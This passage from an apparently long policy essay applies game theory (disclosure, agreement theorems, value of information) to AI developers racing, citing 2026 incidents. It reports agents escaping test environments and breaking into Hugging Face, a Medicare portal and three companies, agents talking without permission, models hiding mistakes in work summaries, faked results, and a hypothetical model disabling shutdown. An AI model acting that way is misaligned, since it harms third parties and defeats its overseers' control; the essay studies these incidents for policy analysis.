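100 × (1 − √(1 − *p*)) / *p*

and everything above it stays hidden. The cutoff reaches 91 when *p* is 99 percent. A rule that made developers run the test and announce that they had run it would therefore draw out most results without requiring anyone to publish them. If the test were optional, a developer that feared the answer could avoid looking.

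### Three break-ins in 2026

Real developers do sometimes have nothing to report because they haven't looked, as events in 2026 showed.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (OpenAI's role on 21 July) |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 23 September |
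| Gemini model enters three companies | May | Late July | Mid-September |

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, noticed the July break-in and announced it within days. OpenAI's security staff received an alert on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), they found out only when they asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials and learned that it already had.

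An internal team at OpenAI had already noticed in late May that agents were communicating without permission and reaching the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, Axios reported, but on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, so the evidence was not even mutual knowledge among the people inside OpenAI who needed it. Evaluations soon resumed.

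After the break-in became public, OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and let three outside researchers investigate how its agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The investigation covered events from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signs in May. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a narrower window, from 7 to 13 July. In a comment on the investigators' report, one reader objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms, and asked for the kind of access that investigators of American plane crashes get.

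The Medicare incident took much longer to come out. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to a portal for health statistics and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found this only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI emailed the agency Services Australia on 10 September, at an address for tip-offs from the public, and the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI attributed its own delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

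Google didn't learn what its Gemini model had done until late July, when it heard from Irregular, the firm that had run the test. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google informed the three companies and federal authorities, but confirmed the incidents publicly only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google saw no need to disclose the incidents publicly because the companies had not been harmed. Google also didn't count the incidents as misalignment, because the model had stopped once it identified the systems as real.

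The Hugging Face incident came out quickly because the victim noticed it and chose to publish. The Australian government's systems had failed to detect the Medicare breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that investigators would look into why. So although the Medicare and Gemini incidents happened in the outside world, the evidence of them remained private and unavailable to rivals for several weeks.

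### What did publicity change?

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model, paused one kind of training for models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. Either the publicity or OpenAI's own new evidence could explain the pause, because both came within the same week. The public heard about the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible.

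Comparing two of OpenAI's own responses is more revealing, because the evidence was similar but the second response was much stronger. In late May, staff saw agents reach the internet without permission, and training continued. In September, a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

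Publicity probably accounts for some of the difference, but by September OpenAI also knew what such behaviour could lead to. Under its new rules, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI might have learned the same lesson from a break-in that the press never reported. Google, which knew of the Gemini incidents privately for weeks, worked with Irregular to change the testing process. That was a much smaller response, but the incidents were also much less serious.

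OpenAI's decision to shelve its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is a better test of internal evidence because it didn't follow from an accident involving that model. OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release the model in October as planned. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised tasks and on telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

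So internal tests could persuade a developer to give up a planned release. But OpenAI was also under public pressure at the time. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* notes that a Senate subcommittee was holding a hearing on rogue agents that week and that Florida's attorney general had been suing OpenAI since June. A model that misleads users is also a worse product, and OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model for later models. A company gives up less by shelving a release than by halting development, so the decision doesn't show that private findings alone could get a company to stop racing.

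Publicity had a clearer effect on what other companies disclosed. Anthropic and Meta revealed break-ins by their own models in the weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and Irregular told Google about Gemini only after reports of it. Dye's argument suggests one reason. Before July, a developer's silence could easily mean that it had never searched its logs for break-ins. Afterwards, people would expect any responsible developer to have done so. If that raised *p* from 50 to 96 percent, the cutoff would rise from about 59 to 83, and developers would publish findings they would previously have withheld. Fear of leaks could have had the same effect.

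### Quiet is also public news

When nothing goes wrong, everyone can see that too. Suppose people think there is a 50 percent chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology would cause a visible accident in 10 percent of years while a safe one never would. A dangerous technology has a 0.9⁵ chance, or about 59 percent, of getting through five years without an accident. After five quiet years, the probability of danger is therefore

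(0.5 × 0.9⁵) / (0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5) ≈ 37%

This can change the game between two developers. Suppose *k* is 1/2, and *r* is 2.4 if the technology is dangerous and 0 if it is safe. At a 50 percent chance of danger, the average *r* is 1.2 and the game is a stag hunt. If that chance falls to 37 percent without anyone making the technology safer, the average falls to 0.89 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, where mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium.

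People who draw this conclusion may be forgetting that restraint could be the reason there were no accidents. By preventing accidents, successful precautions can weaken the case for keeping them. If accidents happen mostly when developers race, five years without one are weak evidence of what would happen if they started racing again.

The calculation also assumes that the public hears about every accident. If half stayed secret, five quiet years would lower the probability only to 44 percent. In May and June 2026, for example, AI agents entered three companies' systems and a government portal, and the public didn't learn of it until September.

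### When accidents fail to convince

An accident raises people's estimate of the danger only if they think it would be more likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one. If they think it would be four times as likely, a 50 percent belief in danger rises to 80 percent. If they attribute it to an ordinary mistake that is equally likely in either world, their belief doesn't change.

Many people blamed the 2026 incidents on ordinary mistakes. Kerns (2026) wrote in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the details pointed to human error. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) offers a similar diagnosis in its title. Some evidence supports this explanation. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and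 software it uses for ChatGPT, and that its monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

But OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication between agents had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had rewarded some of the misbehaviour. Researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security controls alone wouldn't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The two readings are compatible, because a company can fix the fault behind one accident and still be training models that look for other faults.

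Public incidents may also have less effect as they accumulate. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Once people expect such incidents, they learn little from another one. They may even be reassured that none has been catastrophic. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the world is dangerous, and that in a dangerous world one incident in 50 would end in catastrophe. After 44 incidents without one, their estimate should fall to 29 percent. This reasoning would be sound if the next incident were like the earlier ones, but newer models can do more damage.

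The public doesn't seem to have become indifferent yet. The Medicare breach came to light two months after the one at Hugging Face and did far less damage, but Australia's government responded by setting up a task force and considering whether OpenAI had committed a crime. Information Age reported that the breach also strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

The most serious worry about relying on accidents is that the worst failures may give no warning. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". A capable system with bad aims might behave well for as long as its developers could correct it. In that case a dangerous world would look like a safe one, and someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance of danger should think the same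 after five years without an accident.

No public accident can settle whether a system is hiding its aims before it acts on them, but internal evidence might. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI disclosed in September that on 9 July it had discovered that instances of a model in training had altered summaries of their own work to hide mistakes. Such findings are far from proof that a model is waiting to act on hidden aims, but they show that developers can catch some concealment in the laboratory before it causes an accident.

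### What private reporting can do

OpenAI published that finding and five others under a voluntary framework for disclosing misalignment. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that any employee can flag a case, and OpenAI then decides whether to publish it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but complex cases have no deadline. Since the most alarming cases are likely to be complex, the findings that rivals most need to hear about could stay private for months.

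Developers might be more willing to report incidents to a regulator, which could promise confidentiality, compare incidents across companies and send its own staff to check the evidence. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI says it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government, and that the industry has no common standard for disclosure.

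But if A and B each report an alarming finding to a regulator in confidence, they know no more about each other than before. The regulator would have to tell them both together, as the outside tester did at the start. An industry forum could do this without a regulator, but its members would be rivals, and the others couldn't tell whether a silent member had nothing to report or was holding back its worst result. Developers in other countries might not belong to the forum.

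The recipients of a private report may also want to keep it private. When Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach, its head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publicise it without the other's consent.

Confidential reporting also lets the public mistake a year without publicized incidents for a safe one. A regulator could reduce this problem by regularly publishing how many serious incidents each company had reported, without the details that reveal what the models can do. If it also checked the companies' logs, a year with no reported incidents would be real evidence of safety.

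## What if rivals read the same evidence differently?

Even if a regulator reads an alarming result to A and B in the same room, they may leave with different views of the danger. It is common knowledge between them that both heard the result, but Lewis's account also requires listeners to share background information and standards of inference, and rivals may not. Officials in two countries could each know what the International AI Safety Report says, and know that the other knows, yet one could conclude that AI is an emergency and the other that it is a distant worry.

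### The agreement theorem

Aumann's theorem rules out such a disagreement under certain conditions. A *prior* is the probability a person gives an event before seeing the evidence, and a *posterior* is the probability afterwards. The theorem says that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal.

The proof uses the set M(ω), which contains every state that the chain of doubts can reach. Suppose it is common knowledge that A puts the danger at 60 percent. Then A must put it at 60 percent in each of its cells inside M(ω). These cells make up all of M(ω), so A's average over M(ω) is also 60 percent. If B's number is also common knowledge, it must equal B's average over M(ω) for the same reason. With a common prior, the two averages are equal, so A and B must have the same number.

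Two rivals can know each other's estimates of the danger and still disagree, if those estimates aren't common knowledge. In Aumann's example there are four equally likely states. A can tell only whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two, and B can tell only whether it is the fourth. Suppose there is danger in states 1 and 4, and the true state is 1. A puts the probability of danger at 1/2 and B puts it at 1/3, and each knows the other's estimate. But the estimates aren't common knowledge, because B can't rule out state 3, where A wouldn't know whether B's estimate was 1/3 or 1.

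If A and B tell each other their estimates, the estimates converge. B says "one third", so A can rule out state 4. If the state were 3, A would now know there was no danger. When A repeats "one half", B can rule out state 3 as well, and moves to one half.

Two AI developers, A and B, might not converge like this. A has to trust that B is reporting its real estimate, even though B has a reason to exaggerate. Assuming a common prior is a bigger problem. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for different probabilities. That is plausible for dice, but nobody has a record of how often advanced AI ends in catastrophe. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance, not randomness, and that probabilities are not always the best way to express it.

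Aumann thought his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly about probabilities. He also passed on a suggestion by the psychologist Amos Tversky that people may disregard information they find unpleasant. If so, a company that has spent billions on its next model might disregard a warning about it.

### One test result, two different games

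Suppose AI is either safe or dangerous, and that if it is dangerous, a single racer is enough to cause a catastrophe whose harm to each developer is four times the gain from racing. As before, *k* is 1/2. A thinks the chance that AI is dangerous is 50 percent, and B thinks it is 5 percent. A tester then announces a result that both consider four times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe.

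| | B, the sceptic | A, the believer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger before the test | 5% | 50% |
| Expected damage *r* before the test | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Chance of danger after the test | 17% | 80% |
| Expected damage *r* after the test | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| Best choice after the test | Race, whatever A does | Restrain, whatever B does |

Both developers have updated correctly and agree about what the test showed, yet the gap between their estimates has grown from 45 percentage points to 63. Publicity can't help, because neither developer's choice depends on what it expects of the other. B would race even if A's restraint were common knowledge. They could still make a deal, since B expects to gain only 0.3 by racing alone, while A expects to lose 3.2 if B does. Both would be better off if A gave B something between those amounts to stop, provided A could check that B had stopped.

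Stronger evidence would change B's choice before the two agreed about the danger. If the result were eight times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, B would put the danger at 30 percent and *r* at about 1.2. B would then hold back if it were at least about two-thirds sure that A would too, and it could be almost certain of that because A's *r* would be 3.6. So B can be less worried than A and still hold back, as long as it takes the danger moderately seriously and knows that A is frightened.

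### When people disagree about what a result means

Rivals can also disagree about the test itself. Suppose A and B both put the chance of a dangerous world at 30 percent, so each has an *r* of 1.2 and they are in a stag hunt. A tester then announces that a model has disabled its shutdown mechanism. A considers this announcement four times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one. B considers it only half as likely, because B thinks the test practically prompted the behaviour and is reassured that testers are catching such problems early. A's estimate rises to 63 percent and its *r* to 2.5, while B's estimate falls to 18 percent and its *r* to 0.7. The public warning has therefore ended the stag hunt and made B certain to race.

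In Aumann's framework, two rivals who read the same evidence differently never had a common prior, because a prior also covers how likely each test result would be if AI were safe. They may not discover this difference until a result arrives.

Financial markets provide good evidence that people interpret public news differently. In *Differential Interpretation of Public Signals and Trade in Speculative Markets*, Kandel and Pearson (1995) found that trading volume and stock returns around public announcements did not fit the usual assumption that everyone interprets an announcement the same way, and neither did analysts' revisions to their earnings forecasts. Bamber, Barron and Stober, in *Differential interpretations and trading volume*, later found further evidence that heavy trading with little change in price reflects different interpretations of the news. If many shares change hands and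 the price hardly moves, some investors have presumably taken the news as good and others as bad. These investors disagreed even though they had money at stake and quarterly earnings are much easier to interpret than the behaviour of an AI model.

### Would more evidence settle it?

By a standard result in statistics, people who see the same endless stream of evidence will eventually agree, however different their priors. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that this depends on everyone being certain how the evidence relates to the truth.

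To adapt their example, suppose A expects alarms in 80 percent of tests if AI is dangerous and 20 percent if it is safe, while B expects 81 and 19 percent. Each is confident that its figures are accurate to within less than half a percentage point, but allows a tiny chance that the alarms mean nothing. If the rate over a vast number of tests turns out to be 80 percent, A becomes almost sure that AI is dangerous. The rate matches neither of B's predictions, so B decides that the tests are uninformative and returns to its prior. If their priors for danger were one third and two thirds, they end up at least about a third apart whatever the rate is. Before the tests, each would have been nearly certain that it would learn the truth and the other would not.

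The example is artificial, but Acemoglu and colleagues give a more natural one. If inspectors find nuclear residue at three sites in a country, it looks like proof of a secret weapons programme. If they find it everywhere, people start to suspect the instruments. Similarly, an AI tester that warned about every new model could lead sceptics to doubt its tests.

When people are nearly certain what the evidence means, their beliefs come close together and stay close for a long time before they diverge again. That condition doesn't hold for AI, because nobody is nearly certain what a model's behaviour in a test implies about a catastrophe. The political scientist John Bullock argues, in work on partisan voters, that people who learn rationally need not come to agree, and that lasting disagreement is therefore never clear evidence of bias. Likewise, A shouldn't assume that B is careless or lying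 just because B stays calm.

### The least worried developer

How much does one sceptic matter if everyone else is worried? Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models developers who each choose how loosely to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, but beyond some unknown level they cause a catastrophe that strikes everyone. The chance of catastrophe, *F*, depends only on the loosest choice anyone makes. If two developers choose levels *x* and *y*, the first can expect

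(1 − *F*) × π × *x*^α / (*x*^α + *y*^α) − *F*

where a catastrophe costs 1, π is the value of winning, and α measures how much a stronger technology improves the chance of winning.

A developer that is stricter than its rival can loosen its restrictions to match without adding to the danger, so in any equilibrium where nobody randomizes, all developers choose the same level of restriction. That level can last only if no developer wants to loosen further. The developer that values winning most has the most to gain from loosening, so its preferences alone determine how much safety the group can sustain. The group may not achieve that much safety, because a race with no restrictions is always an equilibrium.

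In Polborn's numerical example, the most eager developer values winning only a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe. With two developers and α at 3, the safest equilibrium has a 6.7 percent chance of catastrophe. At α = 30, where a small technical edge nearly always decides the winner, the chance is 42 percent. A single developer would take no risk, but five developers are safer than two. Their chances of catastrophe at the same values of α are 4.5 and 32 percent, because a slight edge is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

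The developers in Polborn's model agree about the risk and differ only in how much they want to win, but the same reasoning applies to developers that disagree about the risk. Suppose two developers, a believer and a sceptic, value winning equally, α is 3, and the believer thinks any level is five times as dangerous as the sceptic does. At the safest level they can sustain, the sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 6.7 percent and the believer puts it at 33 percent. The believer matches that level anyway, because if it alone were stricter, it would lose the contest without making anyone safer.

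This is bleaker than the two-developer game with *k* = 1/2, where the believer at least held back. The difference is that a second racer adds nothing to the danger in Polborn's model. If *k* were 0 in the earlier example, A would also race, and get −2.2 instead of −3.2. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* deals with decisions that any one party can take for everyone, where the most optimistic party tends to act. It says that sufficiently rational parties would allow for this, much as a sensible bidder allows for the chance that the highest bid comes from whoever overestimated the prize. B could ask why every other developer has become frightened, but it could also decide that they are exaggerating to slow it down.

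### Two camps that tried to agree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term questions, and the other two were experts in the field. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. For eight weeks, participants read, argued online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

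The sceptics and the concerned group barely converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, but three of the six who lowered their forecasts credited the response of governments and the public to AI, not the sceptics' arguments. Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's case well. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from what had happened to other large animals when humans arrived.

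Suppose these final forecasts were two developers' estimates of the risk from one racer, and *k* = 1/2. The sceptic would race whatever the other did if the loss from a catastrophe were less than about 830 times the gain from racing. The concerned developer would hold back whatever the other did if the loss were more than 10 times the gain. Between those figures, they would be in the same position as A and B after the test. Above about 1,700 times the gain, both would hold back whatever the other did. One sceptic in the project said that a 1 percent chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25 percent chance. People who think this way don't have to settle their disagreement about the probability to agree on a policy.

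The study was small, its organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, and it is more than three years old. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least about the subject were the least concerned. So ignorance may explain part of the disagreement among experts in general. But people who are already worried are more likely to study AI safety, and the institute's sceptics remained sceptical after many hours of reading.

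Those sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would sway them more than theory, so the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 may have swayed them. But people disagreed about what the break-ins meant, a problem that Rosenberg and colleagues had anticipated. They suggested that, when asked what would follow if an AI resisted being shut down, a worried participant might picture a system defying a government, while a sceptic might picture something harmless that only technically counted as resistance.

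### Tests agreed in advance

Rivals could make this kind of reinterpretation harder by agreeing beforehand on a test and on what its results would mean. The participants in the 2023 project looked for questions that could serve as such tests and would be answered by 2030. One of their best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, and the concerned group would become less worried if it was no. But the participants expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Most of the questions that mattered to one camp mattered much less to the other. The sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power, and the concerned group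 wanted to know about progress in alignment research.

Agreeing on a test can also make it weaker. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports an experiment from an adversarial collaboration between theories of consciousness, warns that looking for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can produce one that has little to do with what the theories are about. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in such projects reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. That is a better record than the AI forecasters had, but most of these scholars could run experiments on the question they disagreed about, which is impossible for extinction.

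For two developers, the test would need to look for something that even the sceptic would find hard to explain if AI were safe. Suppose A and B, with their original estimates of 50 and 5 percent, agree that a certain behaviour would appear in 40 percent of tests if AI is dangerous and in only 5 percent if it is safe. B thinks there is about a 7 percent chance of seeing the behaviour, so it has little to fear from agreeing. Because the behaviour is eight times as likely if AI is dangerous, seeing it would be enough for B to hold back alongside A. B could still call the test flawed, but it would have to contradict the figures it announced before the result.

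A takes a risk too. If the behaviour doesn't appear, A's *r* falls from 2.0 to about 1.5, and since A knows that B will race, its best choice is to race as well. Racing would be reasonable if AI is safe, but a dangerous AI would pass this test 60 percent of the time.

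## When does more public information leave everyone worse off?

A reassuring test result can lead two developers that were holding back to race. Both can end up worse off, even if the test is perfectly accurate and both interpret it the same way. A developer with no rivals could not expect to be worse off from such a test.

### Deciding alone

Suppose a person who has test X can imitate test Y by adding random noise to X's results. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved that this person can expect to do at least as well with X as with Y, whatever they are deciding and whatever they believed beforehand, because they can always add the noise and act as though they had only Y. The same is true when Y is no test at all, since anyone can imitate that by ignoring X's result.

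For example, suppose there is only one developer, racing brings it a gain of 1, and *r*, the expected damage from racing, is equally likely to be 0.8 or 2. Without further information, the developer holds back and gets 0, because the average damage of 1.4 exceeds the gain. If a tester tells it the true value of *r*, it races when *r* is 0.8, for a net gain of 0.2, and still holds back when *r* is 2. The information is therefore worth 0.1 to it on average.

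### When others hear the news too

Now the developer has a rival, and *k* = 1/2. When both developers know only that *r* averages 1.4, restraint is risk-dominant, and if both choose it, each gets 0. If a tester announces that *r* is 0.8, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and each gets −0.2. On average, the announcement lowers each developer's payoff by 0.1, whereas it raised a lone developer's by 0.1.

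Like a lone developer, A could ignore the announcement. But B would still race, so A would get −0.8 by holding back instead of −0.2 by racing. Both would be better off if they could commit to ignoring the announcement.

Sometimes more information hurts only one side. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, point to games where moving first is an advantage and the second player is worse off for seeing the first player's move. For example, a company that sees that its rival has already built a huge factory may have to settle for a small one. If the company had been unable to see the factory, the rival would have had less reason to build such a large one.

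Knowledge can also hurt the party that acquires it. Suppose A can share some code with B or keep it. If A keeps it, A gets 2 and B gets 3. If A shares it and B uses it as agreed, both get 4. B can also cheat in two ways, and both leave A with 0, but one gives B 6 and the other gives B 0. While B can't tell which is better, cheating gives B only 3 on average, so B keeps to the agreement and A shares the code. If B finds out and A knows it, A expects B to cheat and keeps the code, which leaves both worse off than before.

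If B had found out in secret, A would have shared the code and B would have got 6. B is harmed because A knows that B knows. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argues that the two situations should be compared inside one larger game, where only one player's information changes. He shows that in this comparison, the player who learns more cannot be worse off in equilibrium.

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, more information never hurts the player who receives it (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003, *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*). News also can't hurt both players at once. Two developers can both lose because they share some interests, such as avoiding a catastrophe.

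### What the truth does to two developers

Whether learning the truth leaves A and B worse off depends on what they would have done without it. The next table gives each developer's average payoff for three pairs of equally likely values of *r*, with *k* = 1/2. It assumes that both developers make the risk-dominant choice, which is to race when their estimate of *r* is below 4/3 and to restrain when it is above.

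| Possible values of *r* | If nobody knows which | If a tester tells both the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or 2 | Both restrain: 0 | They race at 0.8 and restrain at 2: −0.1 |
| 0.4 or 1.6 | Both race: −0.5 | They race at 0.4 and restrain at 1.6: +0.2 |
| 1.2 or 1.8 | Both restrain: 0 | They race at 1.2 and restrain at 1.8: −0.4 |

If *r* is either 0.4 or 1.6, with an average of 1, developers who don't know its value race because the average is low enough. If they learn that *r* is 1.6, they don't race, and each avoids a loss of 1.4. If *r* is 0.4, they gladly race whether or not they know it.

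When *r* is either 1.2 or 1.8, developers who don't know which hold back because the average is 1.5. If they learn that it is 1.2, they are still in a stag hunt, but racing is now the risk-dominant choice, and it leaves each of them 0.8 worse off. They can still both hold back if the announcement comes with some reason to expect restraint, such as a promise that both believe. In that case, learning the truth does not leave them worse off.

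No such remedy exists when *r* turns out to be 0.8, because the game is then a prisoner's dilemma.

*Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) gives a condition that separates these two cases. The condition is that, once the players have the information, one combination of payoffs is better for everyone than any other they could reach. Bassan and colleagues prove that when it holds, this best outcome is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium with less information gives any player more. The condition holds whenever *r* is certain to be above 1, since anything but mutual restraint then leaves both developers below 0. It fails when *r* might be 0.8, because a lone racer would then get 0.2, more than it gets from mutual restraint.

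The condition guarantees that information helps, but information can help even when the condition fails. It also fails when *r* is 0.4 or 1.6, yet the truth helped both developers in those cases. Bassan and colleagues show only that when no single outcome is best for everyone, some game with the same possible payoffs has a player who would prefer less information.

### The rule for two developers

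If A and B would race without any evidence, accurate public evidence can't hurt them in expectation. Either they still race, or the evidence raises their estimate of *r* above 4/3 and stops a race in which each would have lost at least 1.

If they would have held back in ignorance, evidence can change their behaviour only by starting a race. The average change in each developer's payoff is then

(chance that the evidence starts a race) × (1 − 1.5*r̄*)

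where *r̄* is the average of *r* in the cases where they race. The change is a loss if *r̄* is above 2/3. So public evidence does harm when fear of the unknown was sustaining restraint and the truth may be mild enough to end the fear, but not mild enough to make a race worthwhile.

If *r* were either 0.4 or 2.4, for example, fear would again hold the developers back if they didn't know which, but learning the truth would gain each of them 0.2 on average. Both developers welcome the race at 0.4. People outside the companies might not, since someone who suffered the same damage as a developer but got none of the gains would lose 0.6 in that race, or 0.3 on average.

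In all of these cases, the reassuring announcement does the harm, and it need not be public to do so. If A and B each learned privately that *r* was exactly 0.8, they would still race. When *r* is 1.2, however, publicity helps because it leaves mutual restraint possible.

### Telling part of the truth

Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, study a game in which an outsider, called the maven, knows something that matters to the players. They ask which outcomes the maven could make the only equilibrium by choosing what to tell the players.

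A safety tester could be such a maven. Suppose *r* is equally likely to be 0.4, 0.8 or 3.4. With no information, the developers hold back and get 0. If the tester always announces the exact value, the developers race when *r* is 0.4 or 0.8, and their average payoff is about 0.07. The tester could instead announce only whether *r* is 0.4. If it isn't, the developers know that *r* is 0.8 or 3.4, which averages 2.1, and each holds back regardless of what it expects the other to do. They race only when racing is good for both, and their average payoff rises to about 0.13.

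This works only if the developers can't find out for themselves. A developer whose own test gave 0.8 would race, and its rival might expect it to. The tester would also have to withhold fairly reassuring results, and if companies learned of this, they might stop believing its alarming ones.

### Cooperation that depends on not knowing

Uncertainty about the future can also sustain cooperation. Suppose A and B have agreed to hold back, *r* is 0.8, and either would gain 0.2 by breaking the agreement today. The agreement survives only if each expects to lose more than 0.2 later, when the other stops cooperating. Suppose future cooperation is equally likely to be worth 0.1 or 0.5 to each. The average is 0.3, so both keep the agreement while they don't know the actual value. Public news that the value is 0.1 would end the agreement, while news that it is 0.5 would change nothing, since they were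 already cooperating.

Kloosterman (2015), in *Public information in Markov games*, studies players who face a changing series of games and get public signals about which ones are coming. He proves that more informative signals never add to the payoffs players can sustain in equilibrium, and may remove some. The result covers equilibria in which all players behave alike, and it requires a condition on the curvature of payoffs.

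Without such a condition, news could also help. If future cooperation were worth either 0.05 or 0.25, the average would be too low to sustain the agreement, but news that it was worth 0.25 would sustain it. So, as in the one-off game, news is most dangerous to an agreement that already holds.

Kolotilin and Li (2020), in *Relational Communication*, find the same advantage in vagueness when an informed adviser and a decision-maker deal with each other repeatedly and can pay each other. Payments can make the adviser's messages credible, so the adviser could always pass on everything. But the two are sometimes better off together if the adviser sends one vague message for all the situations where the decision-maker would be most tempted to break their informal agreement. In one example, an advocate of looser gun laws tells a politician less when looser laws are most unpopular with voters.

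In the version that Kolotilin and Li solve completely, such vagueness helps only if the decision-maker's preferred choice responds to the facts more than twice as strongly as the choice that is best for the two together. They also find that more patient partners can share more information. When vagueness does help, a public source that revealed the facts would undo it. They conclude that adding public information generally worsens the relationship. The parallel with AI is loose, since safety testers don't pay developers to hold back. But rivals who expect to deal with each other for years should be able to withstand more bad news than rivals who think the race is nearly over.

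### Overreaction to a public signal

So far the public information has been accurate. Public information that contains errors can do harm in a different way, because people give it too much weight. In 2002, Morris and Shin, in *Social Value of Public Information*, modelled this with a version of what John Maynard Keynes called a beauty contest, in which people try to guess what others will choose. (They mention the Hirshleifer effect as a separate way for public news to do damage, by removing the chance to insure.)

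Imagine a large number of developers, each choosing how cautious to be. The right level of caution is θ, which nobody knows. Each developer wants its own level *a* to be close to θ, but also wants to be closer to the others than its competitors are. Its payoff is

−(1 − *w*)(*a* − θ)² − *w*(*L* − *L̄*)

where *w*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on matching others, *L* is the average squared distance between the developer's level and everyone else's, and *L̄* is the average of *L* across all developers. Subtracting *L̄* makes the matching part zero-sum. One developer's success in matching the rest comes at the expense of another's, so the group as a whole gains only from being close to θ.

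Every developer sees the same public signal *y* and a private signal *x* of its own. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error. If α is the precision of the public signal and β that of the private ones, the only equilibrium is for each developer to choose

*a* = (α*y* + (1 − *w*)β*x*) / (α + (1 − *w*)β)

A developer that cared only about θ would weight the two signals by α and β. The wish to match others shrinks the weight on its private signal. The group's expected loss, which is its average squared distance from θ, comes to

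(α + (1 − *w*)²β) / (α + (1 − *w*)β)²

and welfare is minus this number. The next table sets *w* to 3/4 and β to 1.

| Public precision α | Weight on the public signal | Expected loss | Loss if developers weighted signals by precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no signal) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
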